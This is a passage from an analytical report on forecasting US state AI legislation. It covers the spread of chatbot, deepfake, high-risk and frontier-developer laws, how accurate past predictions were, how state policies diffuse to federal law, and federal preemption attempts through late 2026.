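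Other comparisons mostly agree. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares AI models with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, on a running test of AI forecasts. The institute last collected the human predictions in 2024 and extrapolates from them. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' work and so has an interest in the answer, disputes the claim of parity in *Not So Fast*. It describes its own evidence as a small sample, and its objection that professionals lead by a large margin on Metaculus no longer holds.

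These results don't yet show that AI can forecast bills as well as professionals can. The political questions Lu describes concerned matters such as the date of a presidential debate and candidates' approval ratings, and the answers came an average of 38 days after the forecasts. A bill filed in January may take five months to reach a governor, with hardly any press coverage on the way. On some benchmark questions, forecasters also have the help of an existing market price, which most state bills lack. *The copier line* found that 442 of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench scored worse than the market price they had been shown, and none demonstrably beat it.

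Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, likewise leaves open how well AI forecasters' success carries over to less traditional questions. One example is conditional forecasts, such as what a privacy law would contain if it passed. But AI is clearly more practical for forecasting large numbers of bills. Alexander estimates that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, so nobody will hire one for each of 1,500 state AI bills, while a language model could forecast all of them every week.

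### Gains over the base rate

The table shows how much each method improved on the simplest available forecast. For the first three studies, that forecast is the more common outcome or the past rate, and the improvement is the percentage by which the error or score fell.

| Method | Event predicted | Test | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yano and colleagues, without text | Leaving a House committee | Next Congress | 6% fewer errors |
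| Yano and colleagues, full model | Leaving a House committee | Next Congress | 23% fewer errors |
| Nay, earliest version | Enactment by Congress | Next Congress, seven times | Brier score 17% lower |
| Nay, latest version | Enactment by Congress | Next Congress, seven times | Brier score 40% lower, helped by hindsight |
| Eidelman and colleagues, at introduction | Reaching a state floor | Cross-validation | 56% fewer errors |
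| Eidelman and colleagues, with later events | Reaching a state floor | Cross-validation | 81% fewer errors |
| Le and colleagues, text only | Adoption of an AI bill | 99 settled bills | 6 points below the jurisdiction rule |
| Le and colleagues, text and prior events | Adoption of an AI bill | 99 settled bills | 3 points above it, with possible leakage |
| Brookings and Kim | Passage of a state AI bill | None reported | Unknown |
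| Markets and AI forecasters | Passage of a state AI bill | No published record found | Unknown |

The methods can't be ranked by these percentages, because the studies predict different events and use different scores and tests. For an AI bill on the day it is introduced, the most relevant figure is Nay's 17%, which comes from predicting enactment in later Congresses. It may not hold in the states, where a much larger share of bills become law and the relevant facts vary by legislature.

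## Which kinds of AI law have spread among the states

Roughly one state AI bill in ten becomes law, but the rate varies widely by subject. Companion chatbot laws went from two states to twelve in less than a year. No state has since passed a law as broad as Colorado's high-risk AI law, which many lawyers in 2024 expected other states to copy, and Colorado itself has replaced it. The table shows how many states had each of four kinds of law.

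| Kind of law | First adopter | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | Latest count in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High-risk AI | Colorado, 2024 | 1 | 1 | 1, or none if Colorado's replacement doesn't count |
| Mental health chatbots | Utah, 2025 | 0 | 3 | at least 8 (September) |
| Companion chatbots | New York, 2025 | 0 | 2 | 12 (September) |
| Frontier developers | California, 2025 | 0 | 2 | 3 (October) |

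The 2026 chatbot counts come from *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026), and the frontier count from AEI.

In 2026, ten more states adopted companion chatbot laws and one more adopted a frontier developer law. A forecaster who looked only at which states had already adopted each kind of law, and when, would have had little reason to expect this difference. At the end of 2025, California and New York had both kinds, and no other state had either. At that year's rate, each kind would have spread to about two more states in 2026.

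The number of pending bills would have been a better guide. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) lists nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states, but MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes only a handful of bills on catastrophic AI risks in each session. Bill counts give only a few months' warning, though, because many bills are introduced just before or during the session in which they pass or fail.

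### Deepfakes, study bodies and government use

Deepfake laws are the most common kind of AI law, and states began passing them well before ChatGPT. In 2019 Virginia extended its ban on sharing intimate images without consent to faked ones, and Texas made it a crime to publish a deepfake video meant to influence an election within 30 days of the vote. California passed a law of each kind later that year. The first let victims of sexual deepfakes sue, and the second covered the last 60 days of a campaign but exempted material labelled as fake. By late 2025 nearly every state had a law covering sexual deepfakes, and more than half had one on elections.

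MultiState counted 67 deepfake laws for 2025, so some states must have passed more than one that year. Few states have yet to pass a first deepfake law, so the number of adopters is a poor guide to how much legislation is still to come. New laws increasingly cover narrower subjects, each with its own first adopter. For example, Minnesota's 2026 ban on "nudification" tools, which generate fake nude images of real people, was the first of its kind, according to MultiState.

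A shared cause explains the spread of sexual deepfake laws better than imitation does. Image generators became available in every state at about the same time, and each state already had prosecutors and often an intimate-image law it could amend. Few organised groups opposed these bills. Laws on election deepfakes raise harder free speech questions. In August 2025 a federal court struck down two of California's, which gave other legislatures a reason to redraft theirs.

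States began setting up bodies to study AI in 2018, when Vermont created a task force. Vermont also passed an early law on government use of AI in 2022, requiring an inventory of the state's automated decision systems. Connecticut and California passed inventory laws in 2023.

New York's 2025 law on government use went further than an inventory. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, it requires agencies to publish details of their automated decision tools and protects state workers from losing their positions to AI. Laws on government use cost companies little, so states could easily pass them without an example to follow. The adoption dates alone can't rule out imitation, but the laws have no obvious common template.

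A law that orders a study can also help predict a state's next bill. In 2026 Virginia told a legislative commission to recommend a system for licensing independent AI auditors, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The coalition, which advocates such audits, expects a licensing bill in early 2027 if the study works as intended.

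Regulatory sandboxes, which relax some rules for companies testing new products, have a known template, a model act that ALEC finalised in August 2024. The Cato Institute thinks it influenced several states. Utah, the first state with an AI sandbox, passed its law in March 2024, so it can't have copied the final version, and ALEC may have borrowed from Utah. Texas became the second state with an AI sandbox in 2025.

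### Companion chatbots

New York passed the first companion chatbot law in its budget in May 2025, and California's governor signed another, SB 243, that October. Parents had sued Character.AI in 2024 and OpenAI in August 2025 over the suicides of teenagers who had used the companies' chatbots. Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington passed companion chatbot laws in 2026.

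Ten of the 48 remaining states, or 21%, adopted such a law in 2026. That is slightly higher than the share for comprehensive privacy laws in 2023 or 2024, but half the share for breach notification laws in 2005 and 2006.

Babwah Brennen counts 14 states that enacted "companion-chatbot or similar laws" in 2026, as of 1 July, six under full Democratic control and eight under full Republican control. Tobey and colleagues list ten states for 2026, six Democratic and four Republican, so the two counts may differ mainly over which Republican states' laws are similar enough to include.

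Of about 126 chatbot bills, 14 (11%) became law, which is close to the rate for AI bills in general. But 14 of the 37 states where legislators introduced such bills (38%) adopted a law, because many states had several competing bills and only one had to pass. Someone forecasting the number of adopters should therefore estimate each state's chance of passing any chatbot bill, not just a typical bill's chance of passing.

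The next table shows how many of the 12 laws have each feature that Tobey and colleagues describe.

| Provision | Laws with it, out of 12 |
| --- | --- |
| Tell users they are talking to an AI system | 12 |
| Detect suicidal users and refer them to help | 12 |
| Exempt business chatbots or other narrow uses | 11 |
| Add protections for minors | 10 |
| Cover any bot that simulates human conversation | 5 |
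| Escalate repeated or severe signs of crisis | 3 |
| Make a reasonable effort to estimate users' ages | 2 |
| Ban offering minors a bot that could foreseeably harm them in listed ways | 1 |

As with breach notification laws, states agree on the core requirements of chatbot laws but differ over scope and extra duties. Most of the laws cover only bots that seem human and keep up a relationship over several conversations. Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska use broader definitions, so Iowa's law could cover a product that Washington's does not.

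Only New York's and Rhode Island's laws lack added protections for minors. Rhode Island's drafters may have worked from New York's law while most others started closer to California's, though only a comparison of the texts could confirm this. Babwah Brennen finds that most of the 2026 laws build on the New York and California laws, and that Republican-supported bills were more likely to include strong age checks and parental oversight. The party difference is less clear among enacted laws, because the two that require companies to estimate users' ages come from Georgia, a Republican state, and Colorado, a Democratic one.

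Trade groups and advocates interpret this mixture differently. Jones reports that CCIA, a trade association, complains that state AI rules are increasingly fragmented. The Institute for Family Studies examined AI laws passed from 2023 to 2025 in *Patchwork or Consensus* and sees a growing consensus about how Americans want AI regulated. For chatbots, both descriptions are partly right. A company can use much the same disclosure and crisis system in all 12 states, but it may need different rules for deciding which products and users each law covers.

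The spread of chatbot laws best fits a pattern of shared shock followed by imitation. The lawsuits gave legislators everywhere a reason to act, and they could copy the text of the first two laws. They had almost no time to see how those laws worked, since New York's took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026, just as most legislatures were opening their sessions. The White House also helped the laws spread by exempting child safety from its threats against state AI laws. Even so, Florida's House refused to advance a bill with chatbot rules that the state's Republican governor wanted. According to Levy, the House speaker said AI regulation should be left to the federal government.

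### Colorado's law and its failed copies

Colorado's SB 24-205, signed in May 2024, was the first broad state law on high-risk AI. It required developers and deployers of AI used in consequential decisions to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differences in how the systems treat protected groups. Deployers also had to assess the risks of their systems, tell people when the systems were being used, and let people appeal some decisions.

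The template had come largely from Connecticut, where Senator James Maroney had drafted a similar bill, SB 2. He had also brought together legislators from many states, including the sponsor of Colorado's bill, to discuss AI policy. Like Washington's privacy bill, Maroney's text became law in another state before his own. Unlike Maroney's, Washington's model went on to reach 18 other states.

| Date | State | What happened to the broad high-risk bill |
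| --- | --- | --- |
| May 2024 | Connecticut | Passed the Senate but got no House vote after Governor Ned Lamont threatened a veto |
| May 2024 | Colorado | Signed, with the governor asking for changes |
| March 2025 | Virginia | Vetoed by Governor Glenn Youngkin |
| June 2025 | Connecticut | Died in the House after passing the Senate again, with Lamont still opposed |
| June 2025 | Texas | Signed after lawmakers removed many duties on private companies |
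| August 2025 | Colorado | Start date moved from February to June 2026 |
| May 2026 | Colorado | Repealed and replaced before taking effect |

SB 26-189, which replaces Colorado's 2024 AI Act, became law on 14 May 2026 and requires compliance from January 2027, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). Levy describes it as a weaker law that makes companies tell people when AI influences a decision about their job, education, housing or banking. The new law still covers consequential decisions but lacks what made the 2024 law unusual.

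Party control would have been a poor guide to these outcomes. Democratic majorities in the Colorado, Connecticut and Virginia legislatures passed or nearly passed the bills. The main resistance came from governors, two of them Democrats. A model that predicted adoption from full Democratic control would have given Connecticut higher odds than Virginia, but Virginia's bill came closer to becoming law.

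The lack of followers didn't by itself show that Colorado's law had failed to spread, since California's breach notification law also went about two and a half years before Arkansas copied it. But California's law was in force for most of that time and helped expose the ChoicePoint breach. Colorado's law never took effect, so it couldn't reveal cases of discrimination that might have persuaded other states. The veto in Virginia and the repeated delays were better reasons to lower the forecast than the number of adopters.

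Competition and political learning fit this case best, and both worked against adoption. Governor Youngkin argued that Virginia's bill would hurt job creation and investment. Lawmakers elsewhere could see that the first adopter was struggling to keep its own law. Federal threats can't explain the early failures, because Connecticut's bill had died twice and Youngkin had vetoed Virginia's before President Trump issued his executive order in December 2025.

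Parts of the idea have survived in narrower laws. In 2026 Connecticut required employers to tell workers and job applicants when they are interacting with employment-related AI. The same year it enacted chatbot rules, whistleblower protections for employees of frontier developers, and a requirement that digital content carry embedded data showing whether AI made or altered it. One legislature can therefore add to several adoption counts at once, and a forecaster who treats those counts as independent will underestimate how often they rise together.

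Levy's Associated Press report of June 2026 describes this as a shift from wide-ranging bills to targeted ones, but FPF had already described a move from sweeping frameworks to narrower transparency rules in 2025. IAPP says broad AI bills covering many industries were somewhat rare even then. Broad laws had never spread, so the change may be more in what sponsors proposed than in what states were willing to pass.

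### From SB 1047 to Illinois

Frontier developer laws also began with a broad bill that a governor opposed, but in this case Governor Newsom of California vetoed the bill, SB 1047, and a narrower version became the template. SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Newsom objected that it focused on the largest models and could miss dangerous smaller ones.

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, for advice. The group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on 17 June 2025. According to GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), the report first set out the "trust but verify" approach that SB 53 later adopted. Under this approach, companies design their own safety practices and publish evidence about them, and the government gets powers to check their claims.

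Other states were moving toward similar laws before California enacted SB 53. In July 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, compared SB 53 with New York's RAISE Act and a Michigan bill and found that all three would make large developers publish safety protocols. It attributed the shift from liability to transparency partly to the controversy over SB 1047. New York's legislature passed the first version of its bill months before SB 53 became law, so that version came from the same debate rather than from a finished California statute.

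The table compares the main duties in SB 1047 with those in the three enacted laws.

| Duty | SB 1047 (vetoed) | California SB 53 | New York, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Publish a safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Report serious incidents | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Undergo yearly outside audits | Yes | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Be able to shut a model down | Yes | No | No | No |
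| Duties on companies that rent out computing power | Yes | No | No | No |

New York's main addition was an office to oversee developers. Illinois copied most of its text. MultiState calls the three laws' definitions, requirements and enforcement nearly identical, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says Illinois's SB 315 closely mirrors the other two. In all three states, only the attorney general can enforce the law, so individuals can't sue under it.

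Audit requirements show that a provision can return after lawmakers have dropped it. Advocates failed to get audits into either of the first two laws, so the formula from the test on privacy laws, (*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2), would have given audits a 25% chance of appearing in the third. The third law, in Illinois, required them. California left audits out of SB 53 but enacted two measures in 2026 to set standards for AI auditors and register them, so it may become the second state to require audits.

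The reason the laws match is less clear. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* describes them as appearing intentionally coordinated. If so, the shared text came from sponsors and advocates working together rather than from separate states choosing to copy. Companies also had an interest in matching rules. OpenAI endorsed the common framework as the basis for a national standard built by states, which it calls "reverse federalism".

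Demand for uniform rules is probably the best explanation for New York's amendments, but it doesn't fully explain Illinois's bill. Illinois's audit requirement made the state laws less uniform, yet it passed with nearly unanimous support. Learning from results played little part, because New York settled its text before California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and Illinois passed its bill only about five months later. Lawmakers could still learn that such a law was politically possible and that the industry could tolerate it.

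These laws may also have been easier to accept than Colorado's because the duty they impose is disclosure. The law firm Akerman compares SB 315 to federal securities law, which makes companies disclose information and leaves others to judge it. AEI, which generally favours light regulation, calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Yet disclosure alone can't explain which laws spread, since the chatbot laws impose duties on how products behave and spread much further.

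Frontier laws have instead spread little beyond the first three states. In late 2025 The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* named Michigan, Massachusetts and Illinois as states considering laws like SB 53. Of these, only Illinois had enacted one by AEI's October 2026 count. A Utah bill based on the California and New York laws stalled after the White House opposed it. Agreement on what a frontier law should say doesn't mean that many states will pass one, though CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* treats the bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as signs of an emerging consensus. A fourth state would gain little from imposing requirements that the same companies already follow because of the first three states' laws.

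### Which states introduce AI bills

Brookings looked for traits that could explain which states introduce the most AI legislation. The researchers sorted 385 bills, at least one from every state, into those that protect individuals, those that deal with transparency and trust, and those that set up systems for responsible governance. They then used qualitative comparative analysis, as in their study of which bills pass, this time comparing states by the age of the population, income, poverty, the governor's party and how the state votes.

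Two combinations went with many bills overall. One was a young population with Democratic-leaning voters, and the other was high income with a Democratic governor. Together they covered ten states:

- California, Illinois, Maryland, New Jersey, New York and Washington fitted both.
- Nevada and Virginia fitted only the first.
- Connecticut and Massachusetts fitted only the second.

Three combinations were associated with few bills: a Republican-leaning electorate, an older population with low income, and an older population with a Republican governor. The study defines low activity as an absence of AI legislation, which is confusing because every state in the data had introduced at least one bill. Like the study of passage, it fitted its combinations to the same bills it was explaining.

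In January 2026 the researchers concluded that leadership on AI policy would probably cluster in wealthier Democratic states. The laws passed since then allow a rough check, although the study looked at the introduction of bills, not their enactment. California and New York already had chatbot laws. Of the 8 other high-activity states, 2 (25%) adopted one in 2026, compared with 8 of the 40 remaining states (20%). Knowing which states were high-activity was therefore almost no help in predicting which would adopt chatbot laws.

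The study's narrower findings were less predictive. It classed chatbot bills as transparency bills and named Hawaii and Rhode Island as examples of poorer states with Democratic governors that introduce few transparency bills. Both states enacted companion chatbot laws that year.

Frontier laws fit the theory better. All three states with one are on the list of ten, but California and New York acted before Brookings published its conclusion, so only Illinois counts as a test. That one success is weak support for the theory, because eight of the 48 states then without a frontier law were on the list, and a state picked at random would have had a 17% chance of being one of them.

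Party control matters less for whether a state passes any AI law than for what the law covers. According to Babwah Brennen, 69% of states under full Democratic control had enacted an AI law in 2026 by 1 July, compared with 61% of states under full Republican control. A forecaster might therefore expect AI laws from either kind of state, but frontier developer laws mainly from Democratic ones.

### How past predictions turned out

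Few published predictions about state AI laws include a probability or a deadline, so most can be judged only roughly, not with a Brier score. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, Thierer warned Congress in 2025 that many states might import European-style AI regulation, and whether that prediction was right is open to argument.

| Prediction | Date | Result by December 2026 |
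| --- | --- | --- |
| Other states will copy Colorado's high-risk law (common in legal commentary) | 2024 | Wrong so far |
| Many states may import European-style rules (Thierer) | 2025 | Mostly wrong for high-risk laws, debatable for frontier laws |
| Chatbots will be the most active area of state AI policy in 2026 (the annual report of Babwah Brennen's centre) | December 2025 | Right |
| States will introduce more AI bills in 2026 and focus on chatbots and children (MultiState) | Around the end of 2025 | Right |
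| Leadership will cluster in wealthier Democratic states (Brookings) | January 2026 | Right for frontier laws, wrong for chatbots |
| Frontier laws will expand beyond Illinois (Levy) | June 2026 | Undecided |

Whether Thierer was right depends on what counts as European-style regulation. States have nearly stopped considering the broad laws on high-risk AI that most resemble the European Union's. But the GW Regulatory Studies Center thinks the three frontier laws together are moving American regulation towards something comparable to the EU's AI Act. Thierer's warning was also less than a firm prediction, because it described a danger that Congress could prevent.

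The two clearest successes were predictions about chatbot laws, made just before the 2026 sessions. California and New York had recently passed their laws, the lawsuits were in the news, and organisations that track bills could see what legislators were preparing. It is also easier to forecast the busiest subject a few months ahead than to forecast how many states will act. Neither prediction included a number, so either four or ten new chatbot laws that year could have counted as a success.

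The Colorado prediction had a longer horizon and depended on the law surviving in Colorado, other legislatures passing similar bills, and their governors signing them. In May 2024 a forecaster already had some reason to doubt that governors would sign, since Polis had signed Colorado's law with reservations and Lamont had threatened a veto in Connecticut. Treating the first enactment as proof that governors would accept the template ignored these warnings.

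## From the states to Congress: when state laws lead to a federal one

National action can end the spread of a state law in two ways. Congress, a court or the president may extend the policy to the whole country, as the Supreme Court did with same-sex marriage in 2015. Or Congress may preempt the state laws and put a weaker rule, or none, in their place. A forecast of how many states will have an AI law therefore depends partly on what the federal government does. If Congress tends to pass a law once enough states have, the state count might also help predict what Congress will do.

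### 170 state policies

*Predicting the outcomes of policy diffusion from U.S. states to federal law* (Connor and Clauset, 2018) tested that idea on 170 policies that began in the states. Of these, 81 (48%) later became national through an act of Congress, a court ruling or an executive order.

The researchers gave each policy 40 yes-or-no traits, such as its subject, era, region of origin, and whether the first state to adopt it was among the five richest or most liberal. They then fitted a logistic regression to three quarters of the policies, predicted the rest, and repeated the test 1,000 times with different random splits. The predictions were right 57% of the time on average, compared with 52% for always guessing that a policy would not become national. A random forest, which combines many decision trees and can pick up interactions between traits, also scored 57%. A version with only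 the five most useful traits scored 52%.

Starting in a well-known state did not help a policy become national. Connor and Clauset note that states like California, Texas and Massachusetts produced about as many policies that stalled as policies that became national.

Health policy was one of the few subjects with any predictive value, but there was little evidence to learn from. Of 14 health policies that states began adopting after 1980, nine became national. Five of those were part of the Affordable Care Act of 2010 and the other four were part of a 1996 health insurance law, so the nine policies reflect only two decisions by Congress.

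The 48% is too high to use as the chance that a new state law will become federal. It includes court rulings and executive orders, and because of selection bias, the 170 probably leave out laws that stalled after one state.

### How many states are enough

In Connor and Clauset's data, the number of states that had a policy when it became national was spread almost evenly from 1 to 49. Nearly as many policies became national with fewer than 13 or more than 37 states as with a number in between. The average was 24.8 states, close to the old rule of thumb that a policy becomes national once 50% to 60% of states have it, but the wide spread makes that rule a poor predictor for any single policy. Predicting the number from the policies' traits did worse than guessing 25 every time, and even that guess would be wrong by about 12 states on average if the spread were perfectly even.

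There is no sign of a tipping point at 25 states or any other number. As states adopt laws, a forecaster should also revise the guess of how many will have one before Congress acts. Once 25 states have a law and Congress still hasn't acted, every number up to 25 is ruled out, and the remaining numbers average between 37 and 38.

To forecast the year of national action, Connor and Clauset used an S-curve with a ceiling of 50 states. They repeated the following steps 1,000 times:

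1. Draw a random sample, with repeats, from the dates of the first few adoptions.
2. Shift each date by a random amount, typically up to a year or so, to allow for errors and accidents of timing.
3. Fit the S-curve to the altered dates.
4. Pick one of the 81 historical adoption counts at random.
5. Record the year in which the curve reaches that count.

The 1,000 years form a probability distribution. The distribution can be fairly narrow even though the adoption count is almost unpredictable, because the middle of an S-curve is steep. With one adopter at the start and a growth rate of 0.5, the curve reaches 10 states after 5.0 years, 25 after 7.8 and 40 after 10.6. An error of 15 states in either direction from 25 therefore shifts the date by less than three years.

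The researchers checked the method on same-sex marriage and on laws restricting the sale of cold medicines used to make methamphetamine. Congress passed a national version of the cold medicine laws in 2006.

| Policy | Data used | Chance given to the right year | Chance given to within two years of it | Chance given to ten or more years late |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same-sex marriage (2015) | First 5 states | about 8% | 38.7% | 18.4% |
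| Same-sex marriage (2015) | First 10 states | about 10% | 43.6% | 17.5% |
| Methamphetamine (2006) | First 5 states | 7.6% | 38.8% | 17.7% |
| Methamphetamine (2006) | First 10 states | 7.0% | 26.3% | 32.2% |

Spreading the probability evenly over 20 years would have given any five-year window 25%. The model clearly beat that in three rows and barely beat it in the fourth. More data made the methamphetamine forecast worse because the sixth to tenth states had acted slowly, and then 15 states passed laws in 2005. The same kind of burst ruined the early forecasts for breach notification.

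Two cases are too few to establish Connor and Clauset's claim that the model performed very well, especially as both policies were already known to have become national. Every adoption count in step 4 also comes from a policy that became national, so the method assumes that national action will come eventually and forecasts only its timing.

### Two forecasts from 2018

The same paper forecast when two policies that were still spreading would lead to national action. Nine states had legalised recreational marijuana by July 2018, and 25 had "stand your ground" laws. Using all the data then available, the model gave a median year of 2023 for both.

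Neither policy had become national by the end of 2025. The House of Representatives passed bills to end the federal marijuana ban in 2020 and 2022, but the Senate never voted on them. By the end of 2023, 24 states had legalised marijuana, almost exactly the average number that had acted before past policies became national.

These misses are only mild evidence against the model. A median of 2023 means about a 50% chance of no national action by the end of that year, so if the two policies were independent, the chance of no national action on either was 25% under the model. Allowing for the 52% of policies that never become national raises the chance of no action to 76% for each policy and 58% for both, which makes two misses the most likely result.

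The "stand your ground" forecast made 2018 the most likely year because about half of the historical counts were below 25, and the model treated each of those as already reached. The model should have left those counts out, because the policy had gone past them without any national action.

### Breach notification and privacy in Congress

Breach notification counts against the theory that state laws build up until Congress acts. All 50 states have a breach notification law, but Congress has never passed a general one, even though members have introduced bills since 2005. The House passed the Data Accountability and Trust Act in December 2009, but the Senate never voted on it. In 2015 a House committee approved the Data Security and Breach Notification Act, which didn't reach the floor. Both bills would have replaced the state laws with a single standard, and opponents of the 2015 bill objected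 that people in stricter states would lose protection.

Comprehensive privacy bills ran into the same objection and a second one over private lawsuits. An article in Privacy Laws & Business (2021), a specialist journal, compared three bills then in Congress:

| Bill | Preempts state law | Individuals can sue | Enforcement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Information Transparency & Personal Data Control Act | Yes, except for some laws such as those on breaches and biometrics | No | Federal Trade Commission (FTC), with $350 million and 500 new staff |
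| Social Media Privacy Protection and Consumer Rights Act | No clause | No | FTC and state attorneys general |
| Data Care Act | No clause | No | FTC and states |

The article suggested that conflicting state laws could build support for a federal standard, and that Congress might act before new laws in California and Virginia took effect in January 2023. Congress didn't, although it came closer than before. In July 2022 a House committee voted 53 to 2 for the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, a compromise that would have preempted most state privacy laws, as businesses wanted, and given individuals a limited right to sue. House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, a Californian, objected that the bill didn't guarantee the protections Californians already had, and it never got a floor vote. A similar bill, the American Privacy Rights Act, collapsed in June 2024 when the committee cancelled its vote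 after objections from Republican leaders and civil rights groups.

Each new state law seems to make a federal law both more and less likely. It raises the cost of complying with different states' rules, so companies lobby harder for a single federal law. It also gives another state's representatives a law to defend, and California alone has 52 of the 435 seats in the House. That would help explain why the number of states with a law predicts so little about whether Congress will pass one. The timing of the first federal bill may matter more, since a federal law is easier to pass before many states have rules to lose, but the two subjects on which federal bills failed are too few to show this.

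The dispute has also reached children's online safety. Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* reports that a House subcommittee advanced more than a dozen bills that month, some covering chatbots, and that the parties split over preemption and enforcement in the broader bills.

One federal AI law did follow state laws. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, signed on 19 May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images, including deepfakes, without the consent of the person shown, and requires platforms to remove them. Most states already had laws on sexual deepfakes. The act left those laws in place and created no private right to sue, so it avoided both disputes that stopped the privacy bills. It was the only enacted law in Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2025), which ran to December 2025.

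### Attempts to preempt state AI laws

The US Constitution makes federal law supreme, so a valid federal statute displaces state laws that conflict with it. Congress can write this into the statute (express preemption), or a court can infer it from the conflict (implied preemption). A federal rule can be a floor, which states may go beyond, or a ceiling, which they may not. A moratorium goes further than either because it stops state regulation without replacing it with a federal rule.

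The first serious attempt was a ten-year moratorium on state enforcement of most AI laws, which the House passed in May 2025 as part of a budget bill. The Senate removed the moratorium from the bill on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republican lawmakers were promoting similar language by November. That attempt also failed.

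President Trump then acted without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. The order also cut states with "onerous" laws off from part of a federal broadband programme. Alan Butler, who heads the privacy group EPIC, argues that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. An order can't void a state statute by itself, but lawsuits and lost money can still put pressure on a legislature. According to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025), California was the most exposed state because it had enacted more AI regulations than any other since 2016.

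On 1 July 2026 the FTC asked for comments on a statement that relied on implied preemption. Under the statement, a law like Colorado's high-risk AI law is preempted to the extent that it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replied that the agency has no power to preempt such a law. No court had ruled on either theory by the end of November. Broadband Breakfast mentions that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's law, but Colorado replaced the law before any court decided the suits. Levy had reported in June that the White House gave no sign of having taken a state to court, so the two accounts don't quite match.

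Congress has meanwhile considered steadily narrower forms of preemption.

| Date | Proposal | State laws it would displace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May 2025 | Ten-year moratorium | Most AI laws |
| June 2026 | Great American AI Act, a draft | Laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, for three years |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Developer duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports |
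| November 2026 | Revised FRONTIER Act | Only laws weaker than the federal one |

In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the bill's preemption clause could have displaced the frontier developer laws of California, New York and Illinois. The Washington Examiner reported in *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) that the draft drew opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called it the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought its preemption was so sweeping that the draft would do more harm than good as written.

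*Congress Moves at Tech Pace* notes that the sponsors introduced the core of the draft as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, only seven weeks later. The new bill did not preempt generally applicable state laws, state rules for companies that deploy AI, or state laws protecting minors. In November Trahan proposed making the remaining federal standards a minimum that states could exceed, rather than a maximum.

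The balance of parties in Congress explains much of this retreat. In June, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) argued that preemption would need support from both parties. Since then, the midterm elections have given Democrats control of both chambers from January 2027. Bullock also describes a marked shift after Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, with officials who had mostly tried to block state safety laws taking national security risks from AI more seriously.

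### What the federal bills copy

State laws may have influenced the text of the federal bills more than their chances of passing. The July version of the FRONTIER Act, as described in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon, a crime the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or escape from human control. California's SB 53 has the same computing threshold and almost the same casualty figure, damage figure, and list of incident types. The federal bill's yearly audits resemble the requirement that Illinois added.

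According to the summary, the preemption clause is aimed at those state laws. A state law can therefore be preempted and still supply much of the text of the federal law that replaces it. SB 53 is a good starting point for forecasting the content of a federal frontier law, just as it is for forecasting a fourth state's law.

The July bill went beyond what it copied from the states, adding federal powers that no state could easily match, including emergency orders to suspend a model, with fines of up to $10 million per violation per day. The proposals of late 2026 move further from the states' approach. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare three of them.

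| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sponsors | Trahan (Democrat) | Senator Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
| Who checks the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main rule | No binding federal safety standards | Government approval before release | Government safety standards and liability for harm to third parties |
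| Stronger state laws | Remain | Remain | Remain |

All three bills would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would also let the regulator limit how fast a company's AI capabilities grow, though most of the act's measures would not start for 18 months. SB 53 has nothing like that limit or the MONITOR Act's approval requirement. A forecaster relying on state templates would have predicted the bills' definitions well, but not their strongest powers.

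### How the threat affects the states

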